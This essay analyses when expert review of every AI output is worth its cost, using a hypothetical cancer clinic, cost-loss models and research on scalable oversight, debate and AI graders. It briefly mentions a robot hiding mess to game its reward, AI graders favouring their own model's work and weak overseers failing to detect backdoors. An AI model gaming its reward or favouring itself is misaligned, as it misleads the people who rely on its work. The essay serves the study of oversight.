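# The case for unscalable human oversight of AI in narrow, high-stakes uses

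## What are the two ways to oversee an AI system's work?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it.

That definition doesn't specify how much of the output a person has to look at. In a cancer clinic where an AI system drafts a few hundred treatment plans a year, a specialist can compare each draft with the patient's scans and notes, correct or reject it, and sign it before treatment starts. A general chatbot produces far too much for that. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily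 Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Spending one minute on each reply would take more than five million reviewers working eight-hour days, so only software can screen that much traffic.

The clinic uses case-by-case review, in which a qualified person examines each AI output and the evidence behind it before the output takes effect. The reviewer needs the evidence because a specialist who sees only the draft can tell whether the plan is coherent, but not whether it fits the patient. The chatbot company relies on automated oversight, in which software, usually another AI model, checks the outputs while people set the rules and see exceptions or samples.

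Case-by-case review is realistic only in a narrow deployment, one with a defined task, a known kind of input and a limited number of outputs. It is most attractive when the outputs are high-stakes, meaning that a single one can do serious or irreversible harm, so good average performance is not enough. Treatment plans meet both conditions, while most chatbot replies meet neither, although some do great harm.

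### Sampling and exception handling

Many arrangements fall between the clinic and the chatbot. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that people cannot approve every action when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) take long chains of actions. They list several looser forms of human oversight: approval at set checkpoints, live monitoring with the power to step in, review in batches, and review with AI assistance.

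Sampling means reviewing only some outputs to estimate or improve the quality of all of them. It suits problems that show up as a pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes it for research inside AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they could not, development of that piece would stop until they could. A sample is enough here because the auditors are looking for a habit of approving work that nobody understands. Sampling would serve the clinic less well, because reading one plan in twenty would give a rough idea of how good the plans are but leave nineteen patients in twenty with a plan that no specialist had read.

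With exception handling, a person must review the outputs that a rule flags, and the rest go through. The rule can be based on the stakes. For example, according to Bengio and colleagues, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. The rule can also be based on signals from the system itself, such as its reported confidence.

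*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human time such a rule requires. AI agents audited patient records to answer questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent returned a verdict with a stated confidence, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts stood and which went to a clinician. Across 750 cases, two of the sixteen systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first system's audits and only 29.6% of the second's.

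So how much human attention a system needs depends not just on its accuracy but largely on whether its wrong answers are the ones that get flagged. A system that just meets the target still fails on nearly a quarter of its cases, which may be tolerable in a retrospective audit but would not be in a treatment plan. In both systems, most verdicts never reached a clinician, so no clinician reviewed the mistakes that the rule failed to flag.

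### Where scalable oversight came from

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems with limited human effort. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed it among five practical research problems. The paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want to know how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Those signals can mislead the robot, and it may learn to hide the mess under a rug.

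"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly suggests overseeing AI systems by making a small number of careful inspections go further. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its true score on only a fraction of its attempts (the paper suggests a random 10% for a first experiment) but must do well on all of them. It therefore has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true score, and when they stop predicting it. Careful human judgment was thus the standard from the beginning, and the research looked for ways to extend it because there would never be enough. The paper also considers asking a person to approve each potentially dangerous action while a system is learning, but there may be too many actions for people to check, or they may happen too fast for people to judge.

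Two years later, the emphasis moved from the cost of human judgment to its limits. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train a system for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to judge the system's work. In this method, called iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns to imitate what the person and the copies produce together, which makes its copies better helpers in the next round. The experiments covered five toy problems and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person, so they did not show whether people can split up real tasks in this way.

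By 2022 the definition of scalable oversight had expanded to include AI that might surpass its supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. To study it before such systems existed, they adopted an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses a model that knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade only the outcome. In one example, borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician. If the research succeeds, they write, "we will no longer need the experts". The clinic that has a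 specialist sign off on the AI's work assumes that the expert is still needed.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that complex behaviour is hard to evaluate. These problems need different remedies. Keeping the number of outputs small limits the expense, but it doesn't help a reviewer who cannot tell a good output from a bad one, even with more time. Case-by-case review therefore requires outputs that a qualified person can judge, and few enough of them for that person to get through. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

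Three families of methods recur in this research:

- Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in short turns before a human judge, on the bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie.
- AI-written critiques point out flaws that a human checker might overlook, first in text summaries, in work by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and later in computer code, in work by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.
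- AI judges take over the grading itself, as in Constitutional AI, a training method which *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as putting written principles and AI feedback in place of continuous human judgment.

The research programme called scalable oversight differs from the practice of automated oversight. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using the programme's protocols in production. But Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own organisations, and the people in charge may then struggle to verify the AI overseer.

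### Training, blocking and finding faults

Most of these proposals apply during training, before the specialist reads a plan. Irving and colleagues call alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human goals, "a training-time problem". In their scheme, debates teach the system to answer honestly, and after training it can answer without a debate or a judge. They expect human time to run short even during training, so they suggest using a second model to predict the human verdict in most debates.

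Providing a training signal is one of three uses of oversight. A person who compares two answers and marks the better one affects the world only through the model's later behaviour. One careless mark among many thousands does little damage, so the work is close to what Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where no single decision matters much. Mistakes that all the markers share are more serious, because the model learns them.

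Oversight can also block a bad output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, and give the example of a radiologist who corrects the errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. If the radiologist misses an error, it reaches that patient, however accurate the other reports are. Each output also has to wait for review, so blocking takes time even when nothing is wrong.

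The other way is to find faults afterwards. The same framework describes a designer who watches a system over many tasks for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, and eventually retrains it. This protects future cases but comes too late for those already harmed. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A clinic cannot take back a dose of radiation, for example. For AI agents that edit files or make bookings, some developers advocate "undo" and rollback mechanisms, according to Bengio and colleagues, and where those work, a fault found an hour later may do little harm.

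Terminology varies. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and use "oversight" mostly for detecting and remedying failures later or for setting policy. By their definitions, the signing specialist is exercising control. They add that a person whose only role is to approve what the computer has already settled provides only the appearance of control or oversight, because the system has no place for that person's judgment.

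The main potential use of case-by-case review is to block bad outputs. It also produces training data and statistics on faults, but little of either. Suppose the clinic's system drafts 300 plans a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Six bad plans are too few to show whether the system is getting worse, and 300 corrections are a small training set. If the clinic wanted only training data and statistics, it could let the plans go ahead and study them later. The reason to make every patient wait for a specialist must be the chance of stopping one of the six bad plans.

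### What "deliberately unscalable" means

In case-by-case review, human effort grows in proportion to the number of outputs. A specialist who can spare five hours a week for 46 weeks a year has 230 hours, enough to review 345 plans at 40 minutes each. If the clinic sends her 690 plans and changes nothing else, she has 20 minutes for each, and the review becomes weaker without anyone having decided that it should.

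*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. The argument concerns fields where anyone may submit work, producing more of it is easy, and reviewing capacity grows slowly. In scientific publishing, for example, authors who adopted language models raised their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. A clinic has some protection because drafting plans faster with software does not increase the number of patients. It loses that protection if it starts using the same system for other diseases or for other hospitals' patients.

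*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats the mismatch as an "oversight gap". Better tools and freed-up staff time can narrow the gap by raising the capacity for oversight, and more reliable AI systems can narrow it by lowering the demand. An operator can also lower the demand by having the system produce less.

Oversight is deliberately unscalable when the operator accepts a limit on volume in order to keep the specialist's review. Her hours limit the number of AI-drafted plans, and when they run out, further patients wait or get a plan made without the system. The clinic can raise the limit by hiring and training more specialists, but not by having each one read faster. The policy also allows software to help. For example, a program may check the dose arithmetic before the specialist opens the file, as long as its approval does not replace hers.

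Limiting an AI system to the volume that people can review means losing whatever more it could have done, including any good it would have done for the patients who now wait. In return, a qualified person has looked at every output that takes effect, which is worthwhile only if she catches errors that software would miss. When should an operator accept a lower volume so that a person can examine every case, and when would automated checks, with people reviewing the exceptions, protect patients better?

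## When is it worth paying an expert to check every output?

An operator can release an output unchecked and risk a loss, or pay an expert to review it first. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong one goes out, and c the cost of a review. The simplest rule is to review whenever p is greater than c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and cites versions of it going back to 1977. Under this rule, an output with a 30% chance of being wrong should go to a reviewer if the review costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs two fifths.

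This rule assumes a reviewer who catches every error and never spoils good work. A realistic version needs three more quantities:

- d, the catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that the expert detects.
- f, the rate of false rejection: the share of correct outputs that she rejects or changes for the worse.
- R, the cost of one false rejection.

Review then pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R

Paying an expert to check every output is worth it when the loss an average review prevents is greater than the cost of her time plus the average damage she does to correct outputs. A review prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the expert notices. Leaving out the damage to correct outputs would make a reviewer who rejected everything look perfect. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes this weakness in its own measure of AI audits, which an auditor could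 maximize by flagging everything.

To estimate d and f, an operator has to record what reviewers do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes sorting reviews into four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The inequality has no term for unclear cases, which take up a second person's time.

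### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. As before, the clinic's AI system drafts 300 treatment plans a year and gets 2% of them wrong. A wrong plan does $200,000 of harm. The specialist catches 60% of the wrong plans, and each review costs $300 of her time. She also rejects 5% of the sound plans, and redoing each one costs $1,000.

The average review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $2,400 of loss and costs $300 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $349. Over a year, the clinic spends about $105,000 to prevent $720,000 of loss.

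The margin is wide enough to allow for large errors in the assumptions. With the other figures held fixed, review would still pay for itself if the specialist caught only 9% of the wrong plans, if the system got only 0.3% of plans wrong, or if a wrong plan cost only $30,000.

The case for review depends on the size of the losses, though, not on accuracy. Of the 300 plans, six are wrong, and the specialist stops three or four of them. She also rejects about fifteen sound ones. If each false rejection counts as a mistake, review raises mistakes from six a year to about seventeen. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that handing a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model is. The clinic accepts the extra mistakes because redoing a sound plan costs a two-hundredth as much as a wrong plan.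 If her changes to sound plans sometimes hurt patients, and this raised the average cost of a false rejection above about $43,000, the clinic would do better without her review.

Checking every output isn't worth it for a service that sends two million messages a year if a wrong message costs $50 and a review costs $5. If 2% of messages are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, each review prevents an average loss of 60 cents. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of only $1 per message. Reviewing every message would cost $10 million a year and prevent $1.2 million in losses.

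The inequality does not depend on the number of outputs. Full review of the messages is not worthwhile because c is too high relative to L. If each wrong message did $200,000 of harm, reading all two million would be worth the cost too, provided there were enough readers.

### How long to spend, and whether to use the system at all

The clinic also chooses how long the specialist spends on each plan. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. If the specialist catches 60% of errors in 40 minutes, under this model she would catch 37% in 20 minutes and 84% in 80. Halving the time would save $150 a plan but let through $930 more harm. Doubling it would cost another $300 and prevent $960 more harm.

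That calculation is too optimistic if she would miss some errors however long she looked. For this reason, *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a similar curve with a floor. There is evidence that time matters, however. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

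In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the system's error rate and weighs the cost of checking against the cost of missed errors checks less as the system improves. The system makes fewer errors, but she catches a smaller share of them, so the share of all outputs that go out wrong stays the same until the system is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Up to that point, a more accurate system makes the work faster but no safer. A clinic that wants patients to benefit from the improvement therefore has to keep review time fixed.

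The inequality determines whether to review an AI draft, but not whether to use one. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using under full review when checking costs much less than producing the output, as when software copies fields from a document, but not when checking costs nearly as much as deciding. Suppose the clinic's specialist needs two hours to write a plan herself, at the same hourly rate, for a total of $900. A reviewed AI draft costs $349 and leaves 0.8% of plans wrong, an average loss of $1,600 per plan. The AI draft is better only if she gets more than about 0.5% of plans wrong when she works alone.

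### Adding an automated checker

Suppose that software checks the plans before the specialist does, costs almost nothing and catches a share a of the wrong ones, which the clinic then corrects. The specialist can now add value only by catching what the software missed. Each of her reviews prevents a loss of

p·(1 − a)·d′·L

where d′ is her catch rate on the errors that got past the software. Her cost stays at about $349 a plan.

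| Wrong plans the software catches (a) | Share of the rest the specialist catches (d′) | Loss prevented per review | Wrong plans a year without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 60% | $2,400 | 6 |
| 70% | 60% | $720 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 60% | $360 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 60% | $240 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 20% | $240 | 1.8 |

If the expert catches 60% of the wrong plans that the software misses (d′ = 60%), her review stops being worth its cost once the software catches a little more than 85% of all wrong plans. If the software catches 70%, her review is still well worth its cost, but it wouldn't be if she caught only 20% of the wrong plans the software misses.

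In the last two rows, the specialist's review prevents the same $240 of harm and isn't worth its cost, but for different reasons. When the software catches 90%, there is little left for her to find. In the bottom row, nearly two wrong plans a year still reach patients and do $360,000 of harm, but her review is a poor way of finding them. The clinic shouldn't conclude that those plans are safe enough; it needs a different check, such as a specialist from another discipline or software built on other principles.

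One reason d′ would be lower than d is that some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this for breast X-rays, which a specialist reads with software that marks suspicious features. If the specialist and the software fail independently, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their separate chances of missing it. If they tend to struggle with the same X-rays, that chance is higher by a covariance term, which measures how far their difficulties coincide.

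In the clinic, the software misses 30% of errors and the specialist misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 12% of errors get past both. If she catches only 20% of the errors the software misses, 24% get past both. Her overall catch rate can still be 60% in the second case, because she catches 77% of the errors the software also catches, so a clinic that measured only her overall rate would not notice the problem.

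The other reason is that the software changes how she reads. Strigini and colleagues warn that the marks may bias a reader's judgment if she sees them together with the X-ray. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. They consider it safer for the reader to examine the X-ray alone before looking at the marks.

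They also raise the possibility that a designer should make the software less accurate if its failures would then differ more from the reader's. At the clinic, for example, if the software caught only 60% of errors and the specialist caught 60% of the rest, 16% would go undetected, compared with 24% for the more accurate software whose blind spots she shares.

How staff handle the outputs that software does not flag also matters in practice. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of cases in the United States' main food-aid programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also continued ordinary review of other cases. Even at 100%, the AI would still miss the kinds of error it cannot detect. The rates in the simulation are assumptions,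 so the result shows that ordinary review can make up for weak detection, but not how weak detection really is. Similarly, the clinic can hardly measure *a* from six wrong plans a year.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this choice long before AI. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, gave a rule for inspecting incoming parts in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a factory using the rule divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing the finished product if that part is bad. The factory inspects every part if the share of bad parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below.

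One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and a repair $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting about $18 on each 60-circuit television. In his department-store example, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every transaction.

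The rule is to inspect every part or none, because every part carries the same risk. If inspecting one part saves money on average, inspecting the next saves just as much, so stopping halfway gives up half the saving. If inspecting a part loses money on average, inspecting half of them still loses half as much as inspecting them all.

Deming's ratio is the same as c/L in the cost-loss model. For the clinic it is 0.15%, and the specialist's missed errors and false rejections raise the break-even rate to about 0.29%. The system's 2% error rate is well above both. But Deming also assumed that the factory tests the finished product, that a bad part always makes the product fail, and that a replacement is available. Under those assumptions, the factory pays for a repair and the customer never sees the fault. Nobody tests a treatment plan after the specialist signs it, so the clinic's L has to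 include harm to the patient.

The rule also requires a stable process. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) writes that a manufacturer can predict tomorrow's quality only when the process is in statistical control, meaning its results vary at random around a steady level. He says this is not a factory's natural state, and manufacturers achieve it by removing special causes of trouble one at a time. According to SPC for Excel, even a company that has stopped inspecting must keep checking enough parts to know that the supplier's process remains stable.

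Papadakis, who supervised work on inspection technology, studied several manufacturing cases in which Deming's rule called for inspecting every item. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several cases inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

If the developer updates the model or the hospital buys a new scanner, the AI system's old error rate no longer applies, even if no one at the clinic has touched the system. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the new error rate is below some threshold, an operator must audit enough outputs without finding an error, and that number is about three divided by the threshold. At the clinic's threshold of 0.29%, that is about a thousand plans, or more than three years' work. The audits would also have to catch every error, which a specialist with a 60% catch rate cannot do.

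The clinic will therefore often have to decide without knowing p. In Lijo's model, underestimating a system's error rate tenfold costs nearly five times as much as overestimating it tenfold, so an operator that is unsure should review.

### When sampling is better

*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, gives three reasons to test a sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result: testing destroys the product, testing everything costs too much, or testing everything takes too long. The US military used this method for bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have used them all up.

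Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with three bad parts in the last million. A day's delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of bad parts. To raise that to 99.9%, the factory would have to inspect 760 of the 1,000. At the clinic, if the specialist read one plan in twenty, or fifteen a year, she would have about a one in four chance of seeing any of the year's six wrong ones.

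Having experts check a sample of outputs is valuable mainly for what the operator learns. If the messaging service paid experts $50,000 to read 10,000 messages carefully, they would find about 200 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within a third of a percentage point and to see which kinds of message go wrong. If the service then fixed the causes of a quarter of its errors, it would prevent $500,000 of loss a year, almost none of it from correcting the 200 messages.

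Checking only a sample of messages works only if the operator can improve the process, the errors share causes, and the errors in unread messages are tolerable in the meantime. At the clinic, those errors are not tolerable, whatever it might learn from its sample.

Exception handling lies between sampling and full review. Deming's rule treats all parts alike, but an operator that can tell risky outputs from safe ones can apply it to each group separately. If half the clinic's plans were for a simple, common tumour and only 0.1% of those were wrong, reviewing one would prevent an average of $120 of loss and cost $350. The specialist could skip those plans and spend longer on the rest. The weakness is again the errors that the sorting rule fails to flag, which here are any wrong plans for the simple tumour.

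### Scarce reviewers and delay

So far c has been the specialist's pay, which is right only if the clinic can hire more people like her. If it can't, c should be the value of what she would otherwise have done with the time. By the clinic's figures, 40 minutes of review is worth $2,351 before counting her pay, or about $3,500 an hour. She should treat patients instead if that would do more good.

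Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect shortages of expert reviewers to become widespread, because companies can multiply AI systems much faster than anyone can train experts. They conclude that expert review will inevitably be rationed and done by sampling. That may be right for the economy as a whole, but it does not follow that a single clinic must ration or sample if it limits its own volume.

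Suppose the specialist's 230 hours a year have to cover 690 plans instead of 345. According to Lijo's curve, if she reads half the plans for 40 minutes each and the clinic releases the rest unread, between nine and ten wrong plans reach patients. If she reads all 690 for 20 minutes each, between eight and nine do. If the clinic uses only the AI plans she has read for 40 minutes, fewer than three wrong AI plans reach patients, but the other 345 patients have to wait or get a plan made another way. Whether this last policy is best depends on how good those other plans are and how much harm the waiting does.

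The wait for review climbs steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo apply a standard result from queueing theory to teams that review AI output. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of reviewers' time already taken. The following estimates assume that the clinic's plans arrive at random and that review times vary widely. With 150 plans a year, a plan waits less than a day before the specialist starts on it. With 300 it waits about six days, and with 335 about a month.

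That delay affects every patient, while review saves only three or four a year from a wrong plan. At 300 plans a year, review is worth $2,051 per patient after costs. If each day of waiting did more than about $330 of harm, the harm would exceed that benefit. The harm may be close to nothing for a slow-growing tumour, but in an emergency department, where minutes matter, review before treatment could easily do more harm than it prevents. The clinic can avoid much of the delay by keeping the specialist well below full capacity, which means paying her for some hours when she has nothing to review.

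Congestion also weakens the review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who wants to keep the queue moving will sensibly let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and spend less time on high-risk ones. The review then no longer achieves the catch rate that justified it.

### Irreversible losses

An irreversible loss is still finite, so it calls for a stricter limit on the error rate rather than a ban on automation. A mistake that does 10,000 times as much harm as another does no more expected harm if it happens a ten-thousandth as often. In a draft, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, made a version of the argument that no error rate is acceptable when a mistake cannot be undone, but later withdrew it.

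Treating the loss from a wrong plan as infinite would not strengthen the case for expert review. The specialist misses 40% of wrong plans, so even reviewed plans would then be unacceptable.

A finite L may still be impossible to estimate well. Deming held that nobody can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the resulting lost business, and patients' lives are harder to price. But the clinic can often decide without an estimate. Lijo recommends reporting the error cost at which the decision changes and letting readers judge whether the real cost is higher. For the clinic working without software, this threshold is about $29,000, and few people would put the harm from a seriously wrong cancer treatment below it. With software that catches 70% of errors and a specialist who catches a fifth of the rest, the threshold rises to about $290,000, and people could reasonably disagree about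 whether the harm exceeds it.

A reviewer's average catch rate can also overstate how much harm she prevents. Suppose a tenth of the wrong plans account for nine tenths of the harm, and the specialist catches only 20% of those because they look plausible. Her overall catch rate could still be 60%, but each review would prevent about $980 of loss instead of $2,400. An operator with high-stakes outputs therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch, as well as how many. Chatrath and colleagues' method for choosing an oversight policy allows for this by letting an operator set a limit on losses in the worst cases as well as a target for average reliability.

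### Losses that fall on other people

The calculation so far includes all the harm from a wrong plan, but the clinic may not pay for all of it. Patients bear the injury, and an insurer or another hospital may pay for further treatment. A clinic that considered only its own costs would multiply L by the share it expects to pay. Without an automated checker, review would be worth buying if that share was above about 15%. With software that catches 70% of the errors, the share would have to be almost half. Cheap automated checks can therefore lead a clinic to drop expert review even when the review is still worth more than twice its cost, counting the harm to everyone.

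Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion for AI deployment in general. Companies check too little when they bear only part of the cost of failures, and stop checking when they bear none of it. The researchers' proposed remedies include strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, and compulsory insurance.

Liability can also give a clinic reason to review too much, if the clinic must pay in full for every wrong plan it releases but pays nothing for delays or needless changes. Patients bear most of the burden of waiting, and some of the harm when a specialist changes a sound plan for the worse.

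## How well do automated checkers judge expert work?

Whether the clinic still needs its specialist depends largely on the software's catch rate, but few studies measure catch rates in specialist work. Most measure agreement instead. An AI model and several experts grade the same work, and researchers compare how often the AI's grade matches an expert's with how often two experts' grades match.

### Agreement with experts

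For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own jobs. On 220 of the tasks, experts ranked unlabelled work, some by AI models and some by professionals. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader on its GPT-5 model. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

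The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two graders who picked winners at random would agree half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, the automated grader achieved about three quarters of the agreement that experts achieved. It did worse on work by OpenAI's own most capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader agreed with experts, and experts with each other, most often on work by weak models, which was easy to tell from a professional's. A grader that performs well on today's poor drafts may therefore do less well on better ones. OpenAI left out 12 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably, for instance because it had no internet access, and still recommends human experts for grading.

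Automated graders agree with people much more often when the questions are narrow. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, breaks each task into pass-or-fail criteria. Its AI grader agreed with human raters from the relevant field on 96.2% of verdicts, and the raters agreed with each other on 99.8%. Agreement this high suggests that most of the hard judgment went into writing the criteria.

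Agreement is much lower when graders give an overall mark. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders and an AI judge scored answers to business cases. The AI's score was within ten percentage points of a human's 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two humans. The AI also graded more leniently, by 6.4 points on average. Yet when experts reviewed the AI's grading after doing their own, they rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Experts evidently accept grades that differ noticeably from their own, so their approval of a checker's verdicts is weak evidence that the checker is accurate.

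In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law scored 20 statements, and all three agreed on only three of them. The intraclass correlation was 0.367, so little more than a third of the variation in scores came from real differences between the statements. An AI evaluator nonetheless ranked answers in much the same order as the average of the human scores (Kendall's tau was 0.718, where 1 is an identical order). Averaging cancels out individual graders' quirks, so software can match the average more closely than one expert matches another. But rank correlation cannot detect leniency, because if the AI added six points to every score, the order would stay the same and more bad work would pass.

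The evidence in medicine is mixed. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, had physicians and an AI grader judge whether replies to health questions met set criteria. In five of seven subject areas, the AI matched the physicians' judgments better than the average physician did. Auditing a whole patient record is harder. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, the two systems with nearly equal accuracy in the study by Chatrath and colleagues, reached the right verdict in less than three-quarters of cases.

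张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reported for China's Science and Technology Daily on a Cambridge-led study in which three AI models marked 761 undergraduate essays from British universities. Their marks matched the experts' degree class only about half the time, and detailed marking criteria did not solve the problem. The models marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high, and they rewarded length, wide vocabulary and complicated sentences. An essay's mark barely changed when the researchers resubmitted it, so a checker's consistency does not show that it is right. Checking treatment plans is a different task, but a checker with these habits would be least useful on a bad plan that is fluently written.

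Even very high agreement does not guarantee a high catch rate. At the clinic, 98% of plans are right, so a program that approved every plan would agree with a perfect expert 98% of the time and catch none of the wrong ones. In *MKA*, the human raters failed about a third of the criteria. Even if every disagreement were a failure that the AI had passed, the AI would have caught 89% of the failures. At the clinic, where only 2% of plans are wrong, a checker could agree with the expert 96.2% of the time and still miss every wrong plan.

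### Debate and critiques

Debate and AI-written critiques are meant to help a judge see faults she would miss alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories the judge had not read. Two AI debaters with access to the text argued for different answers, and a program verified their quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%.

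The debaters helped partly by showing the judge passages she could not otherwise see. A specialist who already has the scans in front of her has less to gain from that. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. On every type of task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

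*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when the system under review is stronger than its overseer. The researchers rated AI models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. They measured how performance in four oversight games depended on a model's general ability, then estimated the success rate across a 400-point gap using the best chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden-identity game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. These are extrapolations from games, and many real checkers will be as capable as the system they check. Still, reviewing a treatment plan is more like searching code for a hidden flaw than like judging a debate,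 and the estimated success rate for the code task was much lower.

The results for critiques are more encouraging. In a study of text summaries by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues trained an AI critic partly on code into which contractors had deliberately inserted bugs. On naturally occurring errors in AI-written code, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone and caught about as many real bugs. The clinic's specialist could likewise use such a critic to flag possible errors for her to investigate, although each false alarm would take up some of her 40 minutes.

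In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that scalable oversight had progressed only in limited scenarios. Staff at AI companies were already using a simpler method. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output.

### Errors that checker and author share

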